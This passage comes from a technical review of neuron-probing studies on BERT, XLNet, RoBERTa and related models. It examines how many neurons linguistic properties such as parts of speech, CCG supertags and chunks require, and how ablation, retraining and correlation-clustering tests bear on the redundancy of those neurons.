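Here H(*V*) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the attribute's value, and H(*V* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains when the probe uses the selected neurons. This measure can give a different picture from accuracy. On Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65 percent accuracy, about the same as always guessing the most frequent value, and its information score was close to zero.

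With two neurons, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice as much as BERT. With 50 neurons, the gap narrowed to 0.053. BERT therefore spreads these attributes over more neurons than fastText but does not hold much less information about them overall. The wider spread may be because a BERT activation also carries information about the rest of the sentence, whereas a fastText vector describes only a word.

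There are exceptions in both directions. In the Indic languages, BERT's information was more concentrated than fastText's even at two neurons, and with 50 neurons BERT held more information about animacy, gender and number. Two BERT neurons are enough to separate most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones.

### Phrases in RoBERTa

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) found that phrases need many more neurons, 20 to 30 percent of the total. That is 2,000 to 3,000 neurons in RoBERTa, where Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad found 999 for chunking.

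Arps and colleagues took their phrases from full parse trees. In the simple version of their task, the probe classifies each word as beginning a phrase, continuing it, ending it, or forming a phrase alone. The detailed version has more than 100 labels, which also give the type of phrase and sometimes a role such as subject. With all neurons, the probe was 95.9 percent accurate on the simple version and 90.7 percent on the detailed one.

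Several choices could have raised the count. Arps and colleagues looked for the same accuracy as the full probe rather than accuracy within a fixed margin, used different penalties, and averaged the vectors of a word's pieces instead of taking the last. More importantly, their ranking made little difference, because almost any set of this size, even a random one, did about equally well. The 20 to 30 percent is therefore roughly the size at which the choice of neurons stops mattering, rather than a minimal set like those in the table.

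Another task was to name the smallest phrase containing two given words. The top-ranked neurons sometimes did worse than random ones. Arps and colleagues consider the ranking problematic here because it mixes neurons from both words. The dependency probe has the same two-word design, which is another reason to treat its 15 percent with caution.

The study also tested how much a probe for phrases depends on meaning. Arps and colleagues replaced up to two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, which produced nonsense such as "a Dutch snaking group". A probe trained and tested on this text still reached 90.2 percent on the simple task. However, only 20.7 percent of the neurons in the top tenth for ordinary text were also in the top tenth for the nonsense text, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

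Arps and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe for ordinary text uses neurons that carry meaning as well as neurons that carry syntax. If they are right, a minimal set for chunking contains more neurons than syntax needs. But the comparison lacks a baseline. Because the model is so redundant, the top tenth of neurons might also differ between two probes trained on different samples of ordinary text.

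### The unstable count for CCG

In BERT, CCG needs 1,500 neurons at the half-point margin, 698 at two points, and 330 at 97 percent of full accuracy. At 97 percent, it needs the same number of neurons as semantic tags and fewer than half as many as chunks. Dalvi and colleagues' conclusion that CCG and chunking need more neurons than the word-level tasks holds for the average over BERT and XLNet, but not for CCG in BERT.

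One reason for the low count is that the full probe was less accurate than it could have been, which made it easier for a small set of neurons to match. Dalvi and colleagues trained each probe on about 150,000 words. With 1,272 labels and 9,984 neurons, the full CCG probe has 12.7 million weights, or about 85 per training word, and it very probably overfits. Its accuracy was about 90 percent, whereas Durrani and colleagues reached 92.16 percent with 39,101 training sentences. A probe that used only the 768 neurons in layer 7 scored 91.9 percent, so the extra neurons made the full probe worse. For chunking, which has only 22 labels, the layer 7 probe beat the full probe by just half a point.

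The easier target is only part of the explanation. In a separate experiment, Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons whose values rise and fall together, without using any labels, and kept one neuron at random from each group. The most aggressive grouping left between 357 and 443 neurons, depending on the task. CCG accuracy was 89.9 percent with 429 neurons and 89.8 percent with all neurons. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points for parts of speech and 0.2 points for semantic tags. For chunking, it fell from 94.5 to 91.0 percent with 357 neurons. Chunking had the fewest neurons, but only 21 fewer than semantic tags.

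The 2020 counts from Durrani and colleagues offer weak evidence in the same direction. The 698 CCG neurons they list for the two-point margin scored 91.73 percent on the test data, 0.43 points below the full probe. That also meets the half-point margin, for which they list 1,500 neurons. The 600 neurons for chunking lost 1.48 points, so they did not meet the half-point margin. Applying the margin to separate development data would explain the CCG mismatch, but the figure of 1,500 still looks uncertain. In XLNet and Transformer-ELMo, the smaller CCG sets lost 1.44 and 1.91 points, so the large counts for those models are more credible.

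The neuron sets in the redundancy study also differ in how much accuracy they lose. In BERT, the 750 neurons for chunking lost only 0.6 points, while the 330 for CCG lost 1.2. In XLNet, the 690 neurons for CCG lost 0.4 points and the 660 for chunking lost 1.1. In both models, the task with the larger set lost less accuracy, so a smaller set might well have been accurate enough for that task. Small differences in set size between CCG and chunking therefore mean little.

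### Sentence-level tasks on fine-tuned models

Dalvi and colleagues found that tasks about whole sentences often need very few neurons, so complex properties don't always need many. For seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they again counted the neurons needed to reach 97 percent of full accuracy.

| Task | What it asks | Training examples | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
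| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | 30 | 90 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 363,846 | 10 | 20 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 104,743 | 40 | 20 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | 67,349 | 30 | 70 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 5,749 | 290 | 300 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 190 | 170 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 2,490 | 320 | 400 |

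Dalvi and colleagues attribute the low counts to what each task requires. A model needs a lot of capacity to store knowledge about every word for a word-level task. For a sentence-level task, it learns to filter and combine its features into a few high-level features of the sentence.

This explanation depends on a difference in the experimental design. The researchers left the models unchanged for the word-level tasks, but for the sentence-level tasks they first fine-tuned each model, continuing its training on the task itself. The probe then read the activations of a special marker token that represents the whole input. Fine-tuning trains a model to make the answer easy to read from this token, so it is not very surprising that a handful of neurons is sufficient.

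The training sizes support this reading. The four tasks with more than 60,000 examples need between 10 and 90 neurons, and the three with fewer than 6,000 need between 170 and 400. MNLI has about 158 times as many training examples as RTE, and BERT needs 30 neurons for MNLI and 320 for RTE. Since both tasks involve deciding whether one text follows from another, the kind of knowledge involved can hardly explain the tenfold difference.

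Noise may account for some of it. RTE has only 277 test examples, so each one changes accuracy by 0.36 points. When Dalvi and colleagues added layer selection and grouping to their procedure, the neuron count for RTE in BERT dropped from 320 to 30, and accuracy fell by about three points. The GLUE counts come from models already trained on the task, so they are not evidence about how a pretrained BERT represents sentence meaning.

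### Labels, training data and margins

The number of labels alone does not explain how many neurons a property needs, although a probe could need more neurons to separate more categories. Chunking is the clearest counterexample, because it has half as many labels as parts of speech but needs at least twice as many neurons. Semantic tags have 73 labels, compared with 44 for parts of speech, but usually need about as many neurons.

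Dependency labelling is another counterexample. The English task has 49 labels, only five more than part-of-speech tagging, but Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad used 15 percent of the neurons for it and 5 percent for parts of speech. They also found 5 percent sufficient for parts of speech in German and French, which have 52 and 13 labels, although they may not have looked for smaller sets. Arps and colleagues gave the same range, 20 to 30 percent, for a simple task with four labels and a detailed one with more than 100.

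The number of labels probably does matter when it is very small or very large. Most GLUE tasks are yes-or-no decisions, like the grammaticality judgements for which about ten neurons sufficed. CCG has 1,272 labels, which could explain why it needs more neurons than chunking at strict margins, because rare categories may each require neurons that help with little else.

Differences in training data and penalties also don't explain why chunking needs more neurons than parts of speech. Durrani and colleagues had only 8,881 training sentences for chunking and more than 36,000 for each of the other tasks, and used different penalties for different tasks. But when Dalvi and colleagues gave every task the same penalties and about the same number of training words, chunking in BERT still needed 750 neurons, compared with 290 for parts of speech.

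Differences in how hard the tasks are for the probe don't explain the order either. With all of BERT's neurons, Durrani and colleagues reached 92.09 percent on semantic tags and 92.16 percent on CCG, so a half-point margin was equally demanding for both. Yet semantic tags needed 400 neurons to stay within that margin, while CCG needed 1,500.

The accuracy margin affects CCG much more than the other tasks. In BERT, tightening it from two points to half a point adds 150 neurons each for parts of speech and semantic tags, 400 for chunks and about 800 for CCG. In Transformer-ELMo, the same change adds 1,649 neurons for CCG. A few hundred neurons therefore recover most of the CCG accuracy, and much of the difference in neuron count between CCG and the other tasks comes from the last one or two points of accuracy.

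### Percentages of one layer and of all layers

The 35 neurons that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found are 4.6 percent of one layer, while the 400 that parts of speech need in BERT are 4 percent of all 9,984 neurons. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, because they have different bases. Thirty-five neurons are 0.35 percent of all 9,984, and 400 are more than half a layer. The 35 neurons are also for a single attribute with a few values, while the 400 are for a set of 44 tags.

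Results from single layers also show that the larger "minimal" sets are not minimal. Dalvi and colleagues found that the 768 neurons of layer 7 alone scored higher than all 9,984 on both chunking and CCG. Durrani and colleagues list sets of 1,000 and 1,500 neurons for these tasks, which are larger than a layer. Durrani and colleagues' probes had more training data, so the results are not strictly comparable, but layer 7 still came within 0.3 points of their full CCG probe and slightly exceeded their full chunking probe. Ranking neurons across all layers can apparently miss a smaller set within one layer.

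The percentages available for current, larger models are calculated from a set of units that is again different. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) examines the hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 of them in each of 32 layers. It identifies a group of key units from which a classifier can reliably predict whether the next word will be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. This task differs from tagging a word the model has already read, and it has four classes instead of 44.

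*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* also reports shares of hidden units. The highest share that responded to phrases or sentences was 27 percent in Gemma and 22 percent in Gemma 2, far above the figures for the Llama models. This method counts every unit that responds, including duplicates, whereas a minimal set can leave duplicates out. A highly redundant model could therefore have a large share of responding units even if a probe needs only a small set of them.

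### Does syntax need more neurons than meaning?

Semantic tags usually need about as many neurons as parts of speech. The claim that syntax and semantics both need many neurons is therefore wrong about semantics, at least for the word categories researchers have counted. For the meaning of whole sentences, the only counts come from fine-tuned models, and most are very low.

The claim about syntax holds most clearly for phrase boundaries. Chunking needed more neurons than both word-level tasks in every model and at every margin, and neither the number of labels nor the penalties can explain this. For CCG, the claim holds at strict margins but not reliably at loose ones. The 15 percent for dependency labelling also fits the claim, although it is uncertain what total that percentage refers to. "Many" is relative, since even the largest of these sets for BERT leaves out about 85 percent of the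 neurons, or 70 percent if the dependency set is the larger of its two possible sizes.

How much a property depends on context may explain the order better than whether it is syntactic or semantic. Dalvi and colleagues trained probes on BERT's embedding layer, where a word's vector does not yet contain information from neighbouring words. These probes scored lower than probes on all layers, by 5.6 points on parts of speech, 10.5 on semantic tags, 17.1 on chunks and 20.1 on CCG. Chunks and CCG, which lost the most, also need the most neurons at strict margins. The match is imperfect, because semantic tags lost almost twice as many points as parts of speech but need about the same number of neurons.

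## Which word classes need few neurons and which need many?

A probe needs about 400 of BERT's neurons to predict parts of speech, but the number varies widely by tag. Determiners (such as "the") and numbers need as few as 10, while nouns and verbs need many more. The number also varies widely among semantic tags and among chunk labels. The table gives examples from Durrani and colleagues and the later study by Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad.

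| Task | Labels with few neurons | Labels with many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | determiners, numbers, interjections, "to" | nouns, verbs, plural proper nouns |
| Semantic tags | months of the year, equatives ("as tall as you") | locations, organisations |
| Chunks | continuation of a particle | beginning of a verb phrase |

Most labels in the middle column cover closed classes, which rarely gain new words. Nouns and verbs are open classes, because speakers keep inventing new ones. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of "chillax", a blend of "chill" and "relax".

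### Counting neurons for one label

Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks neurons separately for each label and then combines the rankings, so the count for determiners is the number of neurons that the determiner ranking adds to the minimal set for parts of speech. In their 2018 study of translation models, Dalvi and colleagues instead counted the neurons that make up the first 25 percent of each label's weight mass.

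The number of neurons counted for a label depends on how evenly the probe spreads the label's weight. Suppose one label has a single weight of 30 and seventy weights of 1, while another has a hundred weights of 1. Both have a weight mass of 100, but reaching 25 percent of it takes one neuron for the first label and 25 for the second.

A small count therefore means that a few neurons dominate the label's weights. Those neurons alone may not be enough for a probe to recognise determiners. The studies didn't test this, because they retrained their probes on the neurons selected for the whole task rather than on each label's neurons. The probe also picks the label with the highest score, so it may label a word a determiner partly because neurons counted towards nouns and verbs lower the scores for those labels.

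Labels can also share neurons. If each of the 44 part-of-speech tags had its own neurons, a set of 400 would contain only about nine per tag. Durrani and colleagues found far fewer neurons per label in XLNet than in the other models, although the whole task required about as many. XLNet's labels share fewer neurons, so a smaller count for nouns in XLNet than in BERT does not mean that nouns are easier to predict in XLNet.

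### The pattern in other models and languages

The difference between open and closed classes appeared in the translation models before researchers applied the method to BERT. Dalvi and colleagues counted several dozen neurons each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than 10 for question adverbs such as "where" and for German postpositions, and only a couple for months. *Interpreting Arabic Transformer Models* (2022) found few neurons for personal pronouns, conjunctions and prepositions, and more for nouns and adjectives.

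Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad compared English, German and French in multilingual BERT, after converting each language's part-of-speech tags to a common set. Neuron counts followed a very similar pattern in all three languages, with few neurons for determiners and conjunctions and many for nouns and verbs. XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, gave similar results.

A method that does not rank neurons by probe weights gave a similar result. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) ran text in eight other languages through ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. They kept the neurons that responded most selectively to particular parts of speech and assigned each to the class that activated it most. Pronouns and adpositions (prepositions and postpositions) had far fewer of these neurons than nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

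However, a word class can also have few selective neurons because the model spreads information about it widely. Basirat and colleagues warn that the information may lie in neurons that several classes share, which their method leaves out. This could be why pronouns have few selective neurons.

There is less evidence from current large models. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* examined four word classes in Llama-3-8B, all of them open, so it can't show whether closed classes need fewer neurons.

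### Why did German dependency relations take more neurons?

In multilingual BERT, dependency relations took significantly more neurons in German than in English and French. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad attribute this to German's more complex word order. German can split a verb across a sentence, as in "Ich rufe dich morgen an" ("I'll call you tomorrow"), where "rufe" and "an" belong to the verb "anrufen". They also found many more neurons for the compound relation in German, which they attribute to how freely German forms compounds.

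Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The probe receives the two linked words together, so it doesn't have to find the other half of a split verb. The distance between the words could matter only by affecting how the model represents them. German compounds are usually written as one word, whereas a dependency relation links separate words, so frequent compounding doesn't necessarily produce more compound relations.

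Some of the difference may come from the counting method. The study used 15 percent of the neurons in each language, which leaves more neurons per label when there are fewer labels. The German data had 35 relation labels, compared with 40 for French and 49 for English. If labels shared no neurons, German would average 40 percent more neurons per label than English and 14 percent more than French. This could account for part of the gap with English but little of the gap with French. German relations were about as hard to predict as English ones, with the full probes for multilingual BERT scoring 91.45 percent on German and 91.50 percent on English.

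### Neurons for superlatives, places and verbs

Researchers often illustrate a ranking with the words that activate its top neurons most strongly. Besides the RoBERTa neuron for superlatives, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad show others that seem to have a clear role, including two in XLNet:

- Neuron 115 in layer 2 responds to countries and cities, including Paris, Qatar and Doha.
- Neuron 585 in layer 1 ranks highly for third-person singular verbs. Its top words are "achieves", "drops", "installments", "steps", "lapses" and "refunds".

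The verb neuron's label may be misleading. One of its top words, "installments", is a plural noun, and four of the others could be too, so the neuron may respond to a final "-s" rather than to verbs. Other neurons also have top words that don't fit their labels. Another XLNet neuron for locations has Minneapolis and Kobe among its top five words, but also Mwangura, a Kenyan surname. In a translation model, the top ten words of a "month" neuron were nine months and "presidential".

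Such examples show that the ranking can find neurons with recognisable behaviour, but top words reveal only the extreme end of a neuron's range and depend on the text researchers use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found neurons whose top sentences formed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. Neuron 221 seemed related to song titles, but when the researchers tried 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles.

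Finding a neuron that clearly responds to a property is also weak evidence of how many neurons the property needs. XLNet has a neuron for places, yet locations are among the labels that need the most neurons. Sajjad and colleagues note that studying neurons individually misses groups that represent a concept only in combination. Open classes probably depend on such groups more than closed classes do.

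### Few words, little context or little data?

The simplest explanation for the small neuron counts is that closed classes contain few words. The Penn Treebank, the source of the English part-of-speech data, gives every "to" the same tag, so a probe for that tag only has to recognise one word. A probe for months only has to recognise twelve, while a probe for nouns has to find what thousands of different words have in common.

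Numbers don't quite fit this explanation, because there is no limit to how many different numbers can occur in a text. But most of them contain digits, which makes them easy to recognise. The top words for one RoBERTa number neuron were 23, 28, 7.567, 56 and 43. The number of neurons a class needs may therefore depend on how easily a probe can identify the class from the word itself, whether or not the class is small.

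Durrani and colleagues argue instead that function words and other unambiguous words need fewer neurons because they don't require contextual information. The later study adds that open-class words occur in more varied contexts. This is convincing when it comes to choosing the tag, since "the" is almost always a determiner, whereas "drops" can be a noun or a verb.

The vectors of function words vary considerably between contexts, according to earlier work cited by Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*. They studied four newer models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and estimated how many independent directions the vectors of each word class vary in. This number rose and fell earlier in the network for function words than for content words such as nouns and verbs.

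Vallisa and colleagues suggest that the model first expands a function word's representation to cover the many constructions the word can enter, then compresses it once the word's relation to other words is clear. Their measure is not a neuron count, since vectors can vary along a single direction that involves all the neurons in a layer. But it shows that a word's tag can be easy to predict even when its vector depends heavily on the sentence.

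*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) offers only loosely related evidence, because it compares layers rather than neurons. It found that next-word predictions of determiners and adpositions settle in earlier layers than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final one when the final one was a function word or punctuation. This fits the idea that content words need more context, but function words are also very common, which makes them easier to predict.

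Some small counts may reflect a lack of training data. In the Arabic study, the label for mixed dialect took the fewest neurons in its task because it was much rarer than the others. A rare label contributes little to the probe's total error, so the penalties on large weights can exceed the benefit of using more neurons for it. Interjections are rare in newspaper text, and so are continuations of particles, because a particle such as "up" in "gave up" is nearly always a single word. But determiners are among the most common words in English, so rarity cannot explain their small count.

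### Could the probe have memorised the function words?

Memorisation is a particular worry for determiners, because a short list of words covers nearly all of them. A word list also predicts most part-of-speech tags correctly. Dalvi and colleagues tested a lookup that gave each known word its most frequent tag and unknown words the most frequent tag overall. It was 91.6 percent accurate on English, compared with 93.5 percent for the probe on the translation model. The gap was wider on semantic tags, where the lookup reached 84.2 percent and the probe 90.1 percent.

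Hewitt and Liang found signs that probes use word identity. On ELMo's first layer after the word embeddings, their linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on parts of speech, with a selectivity of 26.0 points. On the second layer, accuracy fell to 96.6 percent, but selectivity rose to 31.4 points. They suggest that the first layer may score higher because it makes individual words easier to identify rather than because it represents parts of speech better.

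Antverg and Belinkov point out that memorisation especially helps probes predict parts of speech because the data contain so many function words. They found that the linear probe memorised less than the Gaussian one, which makes the counts from Linguistic Correlation Analysis somewhat more credible. However, the published selectivity scores for those counts cover whole tasks, so they can't show whether the probe memorised determiners in particular.

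Even a separate score for determiners would be hard to interpret. The control task gives "the" one random label wherever it occurs, and the real task gives it the same tag almost everywhere. A probe can learn either label by recognising the word, so selectivity for "the" would be close to zero even if the model had a general category of determiners.

A better test would leave some determiners, such as "these" and "every", out of the probe's training data and check whether it still recognised them. Success would suggest that its neurons represent something the whole class shares. Numbers already come close to this test, because new text regularly contains figures the probe has never seen. It is therefore harder to attribute the small number of neurons needed for numbers to memorised words than it is for determiners.

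## What does removing the top-ranked neurons do to the classifier?

If a ranking is good, removing the top-ranked neurons should reduce a probe's accuracy more than removing the bottom-ranked ones. Researchers test this either by removing neurons from a trained probe or by training a new probe on a subset of neurons, and the results seem to conflict. In BERT, a trained part-of-speech probe that keeps only the bottom-ranked 20 percent of its neurons labels 16.86 percent of words correctly, while a new probe trained on only the bottom 5 percent labels 93.20 percent correctly.

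Both tests change only the recorded activations that the probe receives, not BERT itself.

### Zeroing without retraining

The standard test starts with a probe trained on all neurons. On the test sentences, researchers keep 20 percent of the neurons, about 2,000 in BERT, and set the rest to zero. The probe still uses the weights it learned from the full input. Dalvi and colleagues introduced the test in their 2018 study of translation models, and Durrani and colleagues applied it to BERT with these results (accuracy in percent):

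| Neurons kept | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.04 | 92.09 | 95.01 | 92.16 |
| Top 20% | 90.16 | 84.32 | 89.01 | 75.13 |
| Random 20% | 28.45 | 64.28 | 75.83 | 71.11 |
| Bottom 20% | 16.86 | 59.02 | 66.82 | 59.13 |

In every column, the probe scores highest with the top neurons and lowest with the bottom neurons, and the same holds for XLNet and the two ELMo models. The rankings therefore identify neurons that matter to the probe. With the bottom neurons, the part-of-speech probe does little better than guessing. For comparison, a probe in the 2018 study that was penalized too heavily to learn anything scored 14.30 percent on English parts of speech, presumably by giving every word the same tag.

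All of these probes, including the ones that keep the top neurons, have lost 80 percent of their input, so the test doesn't show how much worse a probe does when only its best few hundred neurons are missing.

For CCG, the top neurons beat the random ones by only 4 points, versus 62 for parts of speech. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex tasks is more spread out across the network, which makes it redundant. If every neuron carries a little of it, a random fifth should do nearly as well as the top fifth.

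The other columns fit this explanation less well, because the complexity of a task doesn't predict how well random neurons do on it. Semantic tags need about as few neurons as parts of speech, yet random neurons score 64.28 percent on semantic tags and only 28.45 percent on parts of speech. In XLNet and ELMo, random neurons even do better on semantic tags than on CCG.

The CCG probe's far weaker penalties may also be a cause, because a probe with evenly spread weights depends less on which neurons remain. The search for penalties also favoured a large gap between top and bottom neurons, but it does not fully explain the gap. In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues used the same weak penalties for every task, and their English part-of-speech probe still scored 84.1 percent with the top fifth of neurons and 21.5 percent with the bottom fifth.

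### Why zeroing costs so much accuracy

A probe can fail after zeroing even if the remaining neurons contain enough information to classify every word correctly. Suppose neurons A and B both take the value 1 on verbs and 0 on other words. A probe gives each a weight of 0.5 and labels a word a verb if the total exceeds 0.6. With both neurons, every verb scores 1 and the probe is always right. Setting B to zero lowers each verb's score to 0.5, so the probe misses all of them, although A still separates verbs from other words perfectly. A new probe trained on A alone would learn a weight of 1 and make no mistakes.

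Zero may also be an unusual value for a neuron. If a neuron normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the information it carries and shifts the probe's scores by an amount that never occurred in training. With about 8,000 neurons at zero, these shifts add up.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose when its inputs are unlike its training images. Their network was 76.68 percent accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with an average value, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so more than four fifths of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the loss of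 information.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which they knew which features mattered. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the uninformative features look important, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features.

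This happened because the formula for the data gave all 16 features a shared source of random noise. A model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing the 12 features disrupted this calculation, but a retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Similarly, a probe can give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about parts of speech because it corrects for noise in another neuron. The probe will then do worse without it.

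Zeroing neurons measures how much one trained probe depends on them. To find out how much information those neurons contain, researchers have to train a new probe on them.

### Training a new probe on the same neurons

The 2018 study by Dalvi and colleagues offers the clearest comparison because they ran both tests on sets of the same size. The table shows the accuracy of probes for their translation models with 20 percent of the neurons. Morphological tags give details such as a word's gender, number or tense.

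| Task | All neurons | Zeroed: top | Zeroed: bottom | Retrained: top | Retrained: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 93.5 | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| English semantic tags | 90.1 | 74.2 | 20.7 | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| German parts of speech | 93.6 | 88.2 | 15.7 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| German morphological tags | 87.3 | 53.2 | 29.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 |

For English parts of speech, retraining the probe shrinks the gap between the top and bottom neurons from 62.6 points to 4. The bottom neurons already contained most of the information, but the original probe gave them too little weight to use it.

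The bottom-ranked neurons did less well when Dalvi and colleagues tested recurrent language models, which read a sentence in one direction only. For German parts of speech, a new probe trained on the top 10 percent of neurons scored 87.2 percent, while one trained on the bottom 10 percent scored 41.7 percent. With 20 percent of the neurons, the bottom set reached 76.5 percent. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information more widely, but they note that the difference could also come from the architecture. A model that reads in one direction may have fewer neurons, which would make 10 percent a smaller set.

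Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad repeated the retraining test on transformers. For each task, they compared the top neurons with equally large random and bottom sets:

| Task and share of neurons | Model | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 5% | BERT | 96.16 | 95.92 | 94.12 | 93.20 |
| | XLNet | 96.19 | 96.49 | 95.19 | 91.20 |
| | RoBERTa | 96.72 | 96.48 | 94.38 | 93.21 |
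| Semantic tags, 5% | BERT | 92.11 | 92.18 | 90.01 | 90.00 |
| | XLNet | 92.68 | 92.72 | 90.37 | 88.80 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.13 | 92.96 | 91.17 | 90.70 |
| Chunks, 10% | BERT | 95.09 | 94.99 | 92.57 | 91.60 |
| | XLNet | 94.15 | 94.62 | 91.63 | 92.35 |
| | RoBERTa | 94.68 | 94.80 | 93.10 | 92.11 |

Random neurons come within 3 points of the top neurons in every row. The bottom neurons are usually a little worse than random ones, although for chunks in XLNet they are better. (These are the pretrained models. Fine-tuning can remove much of this information from the bottom neurons of XLNet and RoBERTa.)

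The ranking does find better neurons, but its advantage is far smaller than it appears in the zeroing test. For parts of speech in BERT, for example, the probe on the top neurons mislabels about 4 words in 100, compared with almost 7 for the probe on the bottom neurons.

### Do the bottom neurons carry grammar or just words?

A probe on the bottom-ranked neurons might do well only because those neurons encode which word is present, and the word alone is enough to predict most parts of speech.

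The probes that Dalvi and colleagues trained on BERT's embedding layer in the redundancy study give a rough idea of how well a classifier can do by recognising words alone, because that layer has no context to draw on. Those probes scored 89.6 percent on parts of speech and 77.5 percent on chunks, while the bottom neurons scored 93.20 and 91.60 percent. The two studies used different amounts of training data, but the 14-point gap on chunks is too large to attribute to that, so the bottom neurons must carry a good deal of information about context. For parts of speech, the gap is less than 4 points, so recognising words could account for most of the score.

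The difference between top and bottom neurons is clearer for dependency labels than for parts of speech. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad tested three models each on English, German and French, using 5 percent of the neurons for parts of speech and 15 percent for dependency labels. With multilingual BERT, the classifier scored 94.60 percent on English parts of speech using the top neurons and 94.48 percent using the bottom ones. On English dependency labels, it scored 91.52 and 88.00 percent.

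The gap was larger for dependency labels in all nine combinations of model and language, even though those sets were three times as large. We would expect a smaller gap if information about complex tasks were always more evenly spread. The CCG result from the zeroing test therefore only weakly supports the general claim, and the published retraining comparisons don't include random or bottom neurons for CCG.

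### Sufficient, but neither unique nor exclusive

The retraining results show that neurons outside a minimal set also carry the information, so other sets can be sufficient too. A random 5 percent of BERT's neurons (499) has only about 25 in common with the top 5 percent, and the bottom 5 percent has none. If researchers randomly divided BERT's neurons into twenty groups, a part-of-speech probe trained on any one group would probably reach about 94 percent accuracy.

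How much better the top-ranked neurons look than random ones depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. In BERT, random sets score 2 to 2.5 points below the full probe, so they fail the strict margins of half a point or one point. But they keep at least 97 percent of the full probe's accuracy, the standard in the redundancy study, as do the random sets for XLNet and RoBERTa. At that standard, Dalvi and colleagues needed 290 ranked neurons for parts of speech in BERT, while 499 random ones are apparently enough. The ranking therefore saves about 200 neurons at most, and is mainly useful for recovering the last two points of accuracy.

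Other networks show similar redundancy. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that in image models, many random subsets of a layer's neurons perform about as well as the whole layer. How small the subsets could be depended on the model's training and the task. In *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025), BERT kept its performance after fine-tuning with only a few of its dimensions, although fine-tuning also lets the model adjust to the missing ones.

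*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) adds a control that the probing studies lack. It pruned BERT down to the parts that looked least useful and fine-tuned them on the GLUE language-understanding tasks, where they still worked fairly well. To check whether any network of that size could learn the tasks, the study also fine-tuned an equally small network with random weights, which scored over 15 points lower on average. The "bad" parts of BERT therefore contained something useful from pretraining. A similar control for probes would show how much of the 93.20 percent on BERT's bottom neurons comes from what BERT learned, and how much a probe could get from an untrained network.

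Redundancy also makes it harder to judge a ranking by retraining. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a trained model need not use every informative feature. If researchers remove the features it relies on and retrain, the new model can switch to features the old one ignored, so its accuracy stays high and a correct ranking looks wrong. Cai and colleagues recommend retraining on only the top features instead. The neuron rankings do well by that standard, since probes on the top neurons nearly match the full probe and beat probes on random neurons. The high scores of the bottom neurons are then evidence of redundancy in the model rather than of a fault in the ranking.

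### Grouping neurons that rise and fall together

The grouping experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, which used no labels, offers another way to measure redundancy. The researchers recorded the activations of all 9,984 neurons on about 44,000 tokens of newspaper text and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons. They then turned each correlation into a distance:

distance(*x*, *y*) = 1 − |corr(*x*, *y*)|

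Two neurons that always rise and fall together have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. The distance is also 0 if one always rises when the other falls, because the formula ignores the correlation's sign. Ignoring the sign makes sense for a linear probe, which can reverse a neuron by giving it a negative weight. Uncorrelated neurons have a distance of 1.

Correlation clustering starts with every neuron in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the average distance between them exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer, larger groups. The new probes then use one random neuron from each group.

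At a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85 percent of BERT's neurons and 92 percent of XLNet's without losing average accuracy over eleven tasks. These figures make XLNet look more redundant than BERT, but they rest on different averages. The BERT figure covers all eleven tasks, while the XLNet figure covers only the four word-level ones. The detailed results allow a fair comparison:

| Neurons left at threshold 0.7 | BERT | XLNet |
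|---|---|---|
| Average over four word-level tasks | 792 (8%) | 830 (8%) |
| Average over all eleven tasks | 1,488 (15%) | 1,514 (15%) |

The two models are almost equally redundant by this measure. More neurons remain for the sentence-level tasks because their activations come from fine-tuned models and from a single marker token per input, where fewer neurons are correlated.

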